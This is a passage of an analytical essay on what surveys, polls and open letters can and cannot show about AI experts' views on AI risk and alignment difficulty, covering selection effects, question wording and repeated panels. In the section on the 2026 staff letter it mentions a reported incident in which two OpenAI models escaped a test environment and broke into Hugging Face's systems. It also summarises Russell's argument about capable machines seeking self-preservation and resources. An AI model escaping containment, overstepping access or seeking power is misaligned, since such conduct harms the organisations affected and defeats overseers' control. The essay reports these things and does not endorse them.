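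Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variance in that opinion. A handful of safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

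Suppose those seven safety researchers rated their familiarity 2 points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, and the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.3. The difference between the seven and the rest would by itself create a correlation of about −0.16, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them. If the correlation nearly disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect who chooses a career in safety.

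Even a robust link between knowing more about AI safety and worrying more could arise because knowledge produces concern, because concern leads people to learn, or both. Field leans towards the first explanation, suggesting that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Surveying the same people over time would help distinguish the two. If knowledge produces concern, people who learn more about safety between two surveys should become more worried than people who started out equally worried but learned less. If concern leads people to learn, those who were more worried at the first survey should learn more before the second.

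An experiment would be better still, because people who choose to read about AI safety may already be worried. An organiser could teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers, then compare the two halves' opinions several months later. Field ran a small version of this, randomly assigning participants one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading an extract for five minutes also teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

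A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. They surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. The average estimate in this group rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

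So hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening, though there was no control group and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave similar estimates to people who knew little. That seems to be evidence against a link between knowledge and concern, but the choice to attend could have hidden one. Newcomers who weren't worried had little reason to attend, so those who came were probably more worried than most newcomers.

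### How worried are people who turn up?

The audience was already very worried before Soares spoke. The median answer was in the 40–60% bin, whereas the median was 5% when ESPAI put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023. ESPAI's organisers kept risk out of their invitation, while the talk was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Kestin and Soares list several other differences:

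- They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised estimates. ESPAI had no such condition.
- Respondents picked one of seven ranges with labels such as "roughly a coin flip", whereas ESPAI's respondents wrote in a number.
- Only 8 of the 89 people who answered both surveys were faculty or academic researchers, while 13 were retired and 22 worked in non-scientific jobs.
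- AI advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

The ranges affect the averages too. Someone who answered exactly 5% in ESPAI would have fallen into the 5–20% range at Harvard, which Kestin and Soares count as 12.5% when they calculate a mean. This could inflate the average of a less worried audience, but it can't account for a median near 50%.

A second question allows a cleaner comparison because three surveys worded it identically. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Differences in date and age might explain some of the gap of about 53 points between the two Harvard groups, but self-selection is the obvious candidate to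 explain much of it.

Organisers can also select for opinion when they choose whom to invite. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, polled those due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would be extinct or permanently disempowered before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

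One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards those views but thought the memos had less influence, since attendees voted on which memos got most attention and many people probably answered before reading them.

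Other critics named groups that might have been under-represented, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people close to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. More academics would probably have lowered the average, and more people from the other two groups would probably have raised it. The poll is useful as a description of the people at the summit, but we can't tell from it whether safety researchers as a whole are more or less worried than they were.

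The summit's mean was about twice the mean for ESPAI's extinction question, though the summit question covered every cause and not only AI. Answers to the two questions were about equally spread out, with standard deviations of 24 and 23 points. The summit's guests agreed much more closely on timing than ESPAI's respondents did. The middle half of the guests' AGI dates fell between 2031 and 2036, while the middle half of ESPAI's dates for full automation of labour ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. Definitions explain some of this difference, because the summit's organisers asked about automating more than 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Even so, a group can largely agree on how soon AGI will arrive and still disagree widely about whether humanity will survive it.

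Small changes to the guest list could alter the results. On average, guests slightly favoured spending less of the community's resources on the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Nearly all of that preference came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner favoured spending more. If the organisers invited more people who expect AGI sooner next year, the overall preference could reverse even if nobody changed their mind.

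### Why can't signatures measure a trend?

Selection is even stronger in open statements than in polls, because people who disagree leave no record. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. CIO Dive reported more than 300 signatories at launch. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That day, 1,134 people had signed it (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

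The second count is nearly four times the first, but this doesn't show that concern rose, because different people could sign each time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, pandemic scientists and a former president of Estonia among the signatories, whereas the 2026 organisers sought company employees. The requests also differed. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction might oppose government involvement, and someone else might want the option of a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

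Mild wording can also attract signatories who disagree with each other, and a count of names doesn't show that disagreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the drafters for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or calling for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race down, while a colleague who also signed was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

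The risk of signing also changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 statement, and Amodei signed it, so staff at both companies risked little by signing and may even have felt pressure to. The statement also appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The same people might not have signed a month earlier. The list had passed 1,200 names by the day after the launch, and published lists usually only grow, because people who change their minds rarely ask to be removed.

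A new kind of signatory may reflect a change of job rather than a change of opinion. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. In 2026, Dawn Song signed as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. She had also signed in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety described her as the most cited scholar in computer security, so at least in her case, Meta's leadership had gained someone who was already concerned.

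### What would the number of eligible people add?

Calculating the share of people who signed requires knowing how many could have signed. Mowshowitz reproduces an attempt by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures at three companies by the number of staff listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
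| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Counting signatures as a share of staff accounts for company growth. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so 350 signatures would have been 45% of its staff then, compared with 3.3% in 2026. Shares also make companies easier to compare. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's.

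However, the figures are reliable only if both columns count the same groups of staff. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. It includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Google's signatories include a security officer at Google Cloud, but a LinkedIn total of about 10,000 is far too low for the whole of Google. The share of eligible Google staff who signed must therefore be much lower than 1.9%. An organiser who wanted to estimate researchers' opinions would need to count research staff separately in both columns.

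Even a correct denominator would not reveal what non-signers think. They might disagree, support the request but dislike petitions, or never have heard of it. If everyone who signed agreed with the statement, between 9.8% and 100% of Anthropic's staff agreed with it, and between 3.3% and 100% of OpenAI's, so we can't tell at which company agreement was more common. The range is narrow only when nearly everyone signs. In November 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees, roughly 90% of the staff, signed a letter demanding that the company's board resign. Only the views of the roughly 10% who didn't sign were left unknown, though some signers may have acted under pressure from colleagues.

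Organisers could get closer to an opinion poll by recording how many people they asked, how many saw the request and how many refused, then asking the same question in the same way a few years later. They would then be running a survey, and could also let people answer "no".

### What happens when a worried employee resigns?

Jacob Coxon appears on akrolsmir's copy of the list as an Anthropic employee. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and putting competition ahead of safety. His resignation would lower a count of worried staff at Anthropic by one, even though he was at least as worried as before.

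On Trask's figures, the departure of one signatory from Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 staff, would lower the share who had signed by less than 0.02 percentage points. One departure from a small team would matter much more. For Anthropic's share to fall from 9.8% to 9%, about 50 signatories would have to leave while everyone else stayed, or the company would have to hire 500 people who would not have signed. At a fast-growing company, hiring can therefore lower the share of worried staff more easily than resignations can.

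Resignations are also a poor guide to what the remaining staff think, because worried researchers may stay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger shared Coxon's serious concern, but he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, even though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he stayed when Coxon left.

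Money affects these decisions too. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. Others with the same fears might have stayed until theirs vested. If many employees become free to sell shares at once, for example after a company goes public, a group of worried people might leave within a few months. A staff survey would then show a sudden fall in concern, and its timing would depend on when employees could sell their shares rather than on news about AI safety.

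The effect on a broader survey such as ESPAI depends on where researchers go when they leave industry. If they move to a university and keep publishing, only the gap between industry and academia changes. If they leave research to campaign or retrain, the average for the whole field changes too.

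## What have experts been asked about alignment difficulty, and can the answers be compared?

Even if exactly the same people answered every survey, nobody could compare the results unless the questions measured the same thing each time. Many of the figures that people quote as evidence about alignment difficulty are really estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which depends on much else. For a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the chance is roughly:

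chance of catastrophe = chance that very advanced AI arrives × chance that its developers fail to align it × chance that someone deploys it anyway × chance that nobody contains the damage

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The table gives three invented experts' estimates for this century.

| Expert | AI arrives | Developers fail to align it | Someone deploys it anyway | Nobody contains the damage | Catastrophe |
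|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 13.5% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.2% |
| C | 100% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 1.2% |

A and B agree about alignment, but A's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is eleven times B's. B and C give the same chance of catastrophe, although B's estimate of the chance that developers fail is six times C's. An organiser who asked only about catastrophe would group B and C together. If B became certain that advanced AI was coming, B's estimate of catastrophe would double even though B's view of alignment hadn't changed.

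Even the chance of failure depends on more than difficulty. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may still expect developers to solve it given thirty years.

### ESPAI's questions about Russell's argument

ESPAI comes closest to asking about difficulty directly. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is worried about machines that make very good decisions, whether or not they are conscious. He argues that human values are hard to define, so the goals people give a machine may not match them. A capable machine will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. If its goal covers only some of the things people care about, it may push the others to extremes. For instance, a system told only to deliver parcels quickly has no reason to avoid hitting pedestrians. Russell compares this to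 the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

ESPAI then asks whether the argument points at an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard it is. The 2016 answers in the table come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 answers from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), and the 2023 answers from AI Impacts' page on that round. About 1,300 people answered each question in 2023.

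| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| How valuable is work on it today? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
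| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| | As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| | More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| | Much more valuable | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| | As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The share of respondents who thought the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% in 2016 to 57% in 2022, then stayed there in 2023. The rise is too large to be chance, but much of it could come from a change in who answered, as with the answers on safety research. Even if every author from 2015 had still been publishing and had come to think the problem harder, about 47% of the newcomers would have had to think so too for the share to reach 57%. That is well above the 33% of respondents who thought so in 2016.

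The share of respondents who thought working on the alignment problem was less valuable than other work fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the answers on difficulty barely changed, but the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. This would make sense if respondents thought alignment was as hard as before but more urgent. Because answers about value can change while answers about difficulty stay about the same, an analyst shouldn't substitute one question for the other.

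In 2016, a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others, and nearly two thirds thought it less valuable. AI Impacts noted the first figure and described the answers as showing "broad support" among machine learning researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That description seems generous for the conclusion that researchers should work on the problem now. It fits the 2023 answers better, since 70% then thought the problem at least as valuable as others.

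In 2023, AI Impacts also asked narrower questions that bear on alignment difficulty. Grace and colleagues report that 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Another question listed eleven traits that some leading systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

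That result is in tension with the answers about Russell's argument. The argument assumes that capable systems will seek resources, yet 86% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important. They may reject that premise and accept the rest, or they may doubt that AI will be capable enough by 2043 for it to apply. Because AI Impacts introduced these questions in 2023, the published results can't yet show a trend.

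### Did researchers come to agree about difficulty?

The published percentages are enough to calculate dispersion. The table scores the five answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most important, most valuable or hardest.

| Question | Average 2016 | Average 2022 | Average 2023 | SD 2016 | SD 2022 | SD 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 3.03 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Value today | 2.24 | 2.85 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
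| Difficulty | 3.10 | 3.64 | 3.62 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

Researchers' answers on difficulty shifted together towards "harder" between 2016 and 2023, without clearly converging or polarising. The average moved half a step, but the standard deviation was almost the same in 2023 as in 2016. The chance that, of two randomly chosen respondents, one thinks the problem easier than others in AI and the other thinks it harder also changed little, from 17% in 2016 to 16% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

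The standard deviations for importance and difficulty both fell by about 0.09 between 2022 and 2023. If roughly as many people answered the Russell questions in 2022 as answered the safety research question (263), each drop is about as large as its margin of error. Dropout could also have contributed if the 2022 respondents who quit early held milder views than those who stayed, which would make the 2022 answers look too spread out.

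The value question is the only one on which dispersion clearly grew after 2016, and roughly half of that growth comes from the scale. In 2016 most people chose one of the two lowest answers, and nobody could go lower than "much less valuable". As the average moved towards the middle, the answers had more room to spread in both directions. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is:

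largest possible SD = √((average − 1) × (5 − average))

This limit rose from 1.85 in 2016 to 2.00 in 2023. The actual standard deviation rose from 50% to 53% of the limit, a much smaller increase than the raw figures show.

### Does the question still mean the same thing?

All of this assumes measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same underlying view give the same answers whenever someone asks them. A simple model shows what can go wrong:

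answer = a + b × view + noise

Here a is the starting point of the scale, b is how strongly a person's view affects their answer, and noise covers misreadings and guesses. If a changes between surveys, the average moves even though nobody's view has. A change in b or in the amount of noise alters the dispersion:

variance of answers = b² × variance of views + variance of noise

If b falls from 1 to 0.8 and there is little noise, the standard deviation drops by about 20%, which looks like convergence. A fall in noise can also look like convergence. When an idea is unfamiliar, some people answer almost at random, and as they come to understand it, their answers may bunch together even if their considered views haven't moved closer. There is little sign that ESPAI's respondents gained this kind of understanding, at least up to 2023. The share who had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would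 arrive was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023.

The phrase "compared to other problems in AI" makes answers from different years even harder to compare, because those problems have changed. In 2016, the median respondent thought it would take AI 8 years to translate text as well as a fluent amateur and almost 10 to write a good high-school history essay. By 2026, AI systems routinely did both. A researcher who thinks alignment is as hard as it was in 2016 could now reasonably change their answer from "as hard" to "harder" because the other problems got easier.

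This probably doesn't explain the whole rise between 2016 and 2022. The first Russell question mostly asks about importance without a comparison, and the share who said the problem was unreal or unimportant fell from 30% to 18%. The published table for 2016 labels the fourth answer "an important problem", while the later surveys use "a very important problem". If respondents saw that label in 2016, some might have answered differently under the later wording, but this shouldn't have much effect on how many called the problem unreal or unimportant.

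The meaning of "alignment" has also broadened. In 2016 the word mostly referred to a hypothetical problem with future machines, but developers now also use it for the daily work of making chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A researcher in 2026 who reads Russell's summary with a chatbot in mind may answer "easier" because that work seems to be going well, yet be as worried as ever about systems far more capable than people. This would shift answers in the opposite direction from the change in other AI problems, so the net effect could be in either direction. Russell's language of utility functions and variables may limit the confusion, but it fits a game-playing program better than a language model.

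Respondents also judged whether society should prioritise safety research more than it currently does, and the baseline for that question moved as the amount of research grew. Someone who wanted the same fixed amount in 2016 and 2023 would have become less likely to answer "more". The share who answered "more" or "much more" still rose, reaching 70% in 2023, so the figures probably understate how much more safety research respondents wanted in 2023 than in 2016.

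If a survey asks several questions about the same attitude, analysts can test for invariance by checking whether the relationships between the answers stay stable. In ESPAI, they changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell while the mean for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment hardly moved, so the gap between them grew from about 2 percentage points to 7. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the change. At least one of the questions seems to have worked differently in 2023, possibly because AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the survey that year, or because new kinds of respondents read the questions differently.

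An experiment is a more reliable test. In 2023, AI Impacts wanted to add research on biased AI systems to its examples of safety research. It showed the expanded list to a random half of respondents and the old list to the rest. The average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain, so Grace and colleagues could reasonably combine the two halves and compare them with earlier years.

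### Did the wording or the people produce the 2%?

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey is harder to compare with ESPAI because both the wording and the respondents differed. The table gives the median probability for each long-run outcome of HLMI.

| Outcome | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues 2019 | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
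| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

Apart from the 2%, the 2019 answers look a lot like those from 2016. Zhang and colleagues wrote to a later set of authors. They also reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, which is why AI Impacts warns that much of their data isn't directly comparable with its own. These medians alone aren't enough to separate the effect of the different respondents from the effect of the different questions. That would take a survey that gave each version to a random half of one group, or one that asked earlier respondents the original questions again. Zhang and colleagues did recontact some people from 2016.

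ESPAI's results show that wording could easily produce a difference of this size. In 2023, every respondent received the question about long-run outcomes and one randomly chosen question out of three about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
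| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The same pool of people therefore gave means from 9% to 19.4%, a range twice as wide as the 5-point fall in the first of these means between 2022 and 2023. That first mean was also 9% in 2016, so 2022 looks like the unusual year. Someone who compared 2016 only with 2022 would report a sharp rise in worry, but a comparison with 2023 would show no change.

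The question in the last row matters most for alignment because it is specifically about losing control. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher probability in both years. After the 2022 round, AI Impacts suggested that this could be due to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a specific, believable story more likely than the broad category it belongs to. The 2023 gap between the two means was 3.2 points, nearly three times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Describing how AI might cause a catastrophe seems to make people think it more likely. Switching from the general question to the specific one could double the median even if no one had become more worried.

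### Why did only 3% name existential risk?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL (2026) report the answers to an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. About 3% of researchers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

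This is compatible with a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, because the open question shows which worry people name first but not how likely they think any of their worries is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation may name misinformation because it is already happening. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might name extinction first because nothing else would be as bad.

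ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities to the UCL respondents. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were not set correctly ranked seventh. The two groups also look similarly optimistic overall. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

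The 3% also looks small partly because there were 51 categories. If each reply had gone into one category and the replies had been spread evenly, each category would have held about 2%. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. One respondent in that category worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with our interests. Combining this category with existential risk would have given a figure between 4% and 7%, because a reply could fall into both.

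Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers are not concerned about existential risk therefore goes beyond the data, since people can be concerned about something without ranking it first. But it would be just as wrong to infer from ESPAI's 5% that researchers are preoccupied with extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals little about their uncertainty or the variety of their concerns. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to people who might not have thought of it, but it can't measure disagreement about alignment. The 96% who did not mention alignment may think it is easy, doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough for it to matter, or think it is very hard but worry more about something else.

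The respondents differed too. O'Donovan and colleagues collected names from 43,325 papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This description addresses part of Grace's complaint that outsiders could not check how the team chose its survey population, though the team calls its approach a convenience sample.

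The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The lower figure of about 4% counts only the responses the team analysed, after dropping incomplete questionnaires and those without recorded consent. The UCL team and AI Impacts asked such different questions that nobody can tell from the two headline figures whether their respondents disagreed about extinction.

### Percentages or one in a million?

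The format in which people give a probability can matter even more than the wording of the question. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people to estimate existential risk from AI as a percentage. Others saw example odds for unlikely events and then gave their estimates as odds of one in some number. According to Grace and colleagues, the estimates given as odds were lower by a factor of almost a million. A factor of a million would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

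The people in this test were college graduates, not AI experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less sensitive to such examples. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. Both points are reasonable, but neither replaces a test on AI researchers. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one Karger and colleagues found would far exceed the difference between 5% and 2%.

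ESPAI has always asked for percentages, so any constant effect of that format would largely cancel out when comparing its rounds. It would not cancel out if someone extended the series with a survey that asked for odds.

The format also affects how much disagreement a survey can detect. Two experts who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million differ by a factor of a thousand but by less than 0.1 percentage points, and both might write 0%. In the 2022 ESPAI, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. Some of them may think it impossible and others only very unlikely, but the standard deviation is calculated as if they agreed exactly.

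## What happens when the same experts are asked again?

When the same people answer the same question twice, neither newcomers nor new wording can explain a change in the results. Few organisers have tried this with AI experts. In 2019 a team went back to the people who had answered the first ESPAI round in 2016, and in spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first survey.

### The 2019 recontact study

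*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on two surveys the team ran at the same time. One went to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the other went to all 352 respondents from 2016. Of those 352, 84 replied (24%). After dropping unusable answers, the team could match 49 people, or 14% of the original group, to their own earlier HLMI forecasts.

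The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, as Grace and colleagues do, but combined the curves so that extreme answers have less influence. This method puts the overall 2016 forecast at 2058, three years earlier than the 2061 that AI Impacts reports.

| Group | Definition of HLMI | Date in 2016 | Date in 2019 | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of authors (289 people in 2019) | Changed | 2058 | 2060 | 42 years | 41 years |
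| The same 49 people | Unchanged | 2062 | 2076 | 46 years | 57 years |

Someone who answers "in 46 years" both times moves their predicted date three years later without becoming more sceptical. Even allowing for that, the predicted wait grew by 11 years among the 49 people asked twice, while it shrank by one year in the separate samples.

Turnover cannot have produced the 14-year shift, because the same people answered both times. But it could explain why the separate samples barely moved. If the 2016 respondents had grown more sceptical while newcomers expected HLMI sooner, the two effects would have roughly cancelled out. For example, if a fifth of the 2019 sample were authors from the 2016 list who now said 2076, the other four fifths would have had to average 2056 for the overall average to be 2060. An analyst who saw only the separate samples would then have missed how much the 2016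 respondents had changed their minds.

The data fit this account but don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues found that the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. With 49 people, a 14-year change in a simple average would be significant by the usual test only if individual revisions had a standard deviation below about 50 years. HLMI forecasts can vary by centuries, so a handful of people switching from 30 years to 300 could push the standard deviation above that level.

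The two groups also got different definitions. The 49 got the 2016 one, which covers every task, while the newly contacted authors got an easier target, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. People with identical beliefs should give an earlier date for the easier target, so the authors contacted in 2019 might have been more sceptical than their predecessors without giving later dates. ESPAI's respondents put full automation of labour more than sixty years later than HLMI, so wording could easily account for the 16 years between 2060 and 2076.

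The matched group saw the same wording both times. AI Impacts had warned that much of the 2019 data was not comparable with its own. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, replied in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that people who had taken part in 2016 received exactly the same question again. Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 ESPAI, agreed that these people's answers are comparable.

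The people who replied may still differ from those who did not. Only 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, against 29% of those who did not, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. This may be why the matched group's first forecast was four years later than that of the 2016 respondents as a whole. However, when the team tested all the traits together, none reliably predicted who replied.

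The 303 people without a matched forecast matter more than any of this. If their forecasts had stayed the same on average, the shift across all 352 would have been roughly 14% of 14 years, or 2 years, the same as the shift between the separate samples. This is approximate because the published dates are not simple averages. In that case, the two results would agree even if newcomers had no effect on the shift.

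Forecasts for particular achievements moved the other way. Of the two separate samples, the 2019 one gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, and its date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was almost 25 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues had made the 2019 milestones harder by asking when someone would achieve them publicly instead of when they would become feasible, so the new wording can't explain the earlier dates. They conclude that researchers' beliefs certainly changed, but different people answered in the two years, so a change in who responded could still have contributed.

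Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the recontacted people and the new authors in how good or bad they expected HLMI to be. This is some evidence against a large gap in overall optimism between the 2016 respondents and later authors, although an average over outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad is a poor measure of views on the worst case. The team pooled the two groups for this question, so the 2% median for an extremely bad outcome comes from both.

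In 2022, AI Impacts asked the respondents from 2016 and 2019 the same questions they had answered before. Its account of the 2022 round includes no results from this group. Those results could show whether the move to 2076 lasted, and whether these respondents were already shortening their forecasts before ChatGPT's release.

### Economists had this problem first

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists to predict US growth, inflation and other figures every quarter since 1968. Its panel keeps changing as forecasters join, leave or skip a quarter. Economists often treat each movement in the survey's average or median forecast as a change in what forecasters think.

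In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) documented how changes in who takes part can distort the aggregate forecast. They recommend following each forecaster's predictions over time instead, and warn against relying on the aggregate when nobody knows what determines who takes part.

Following individuals also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. If half of a panel raises its forecasts by 2 points and the other half lowers them by 2, the average stays the same even though everyone has changed their mind. The panel has polarised if the people who raised their forecasts already had the highest ones, but it may have converged if they had the lowest. An analyst can see the change in overall spread without linking each person's answers across surveys, but needs those links to tell who raised or lowered their forecasts.

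The analysis covers only forecasters who answered both times. If people who are revising their views sharply are more likely to skip a survey, the analysis will make forecasters' views look more stable than they are. Following the same people prevents joiners and leavers from distorting the results within the group studied, but that group may not resemble everyone else.

This precedent is encouraging for AI surveys because it suggests that organisers can learn something about how individuals change their views even if some experts don't answer every survey. But economic forecasters soon find out how much the economy grew, while experts who disagree about whether alignment will be solved before very advanced AI arrives may wait decades for an answer. The AI experts therefore have less reason to revise towards the truth between surveys.

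### Who is on LEAP's panel?

LEAP started in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey its members every month for at least three years. Each survey, or wave, has five or six forecasting questions. The topic changes each time, so the waves do not provide a monthly record of any one opinion. The institute planned to start returning to old questions in the second year.

The organisers looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They drew computer scientists from lists of highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers. The economists were people who study AI's economic effects and members of an established panel of leading economists. Industry experts came from companies with large investments and from teams that had built leading models, and policy experts came from think tanks and similar institutions. Members' recommendations led to 172 more invitations.

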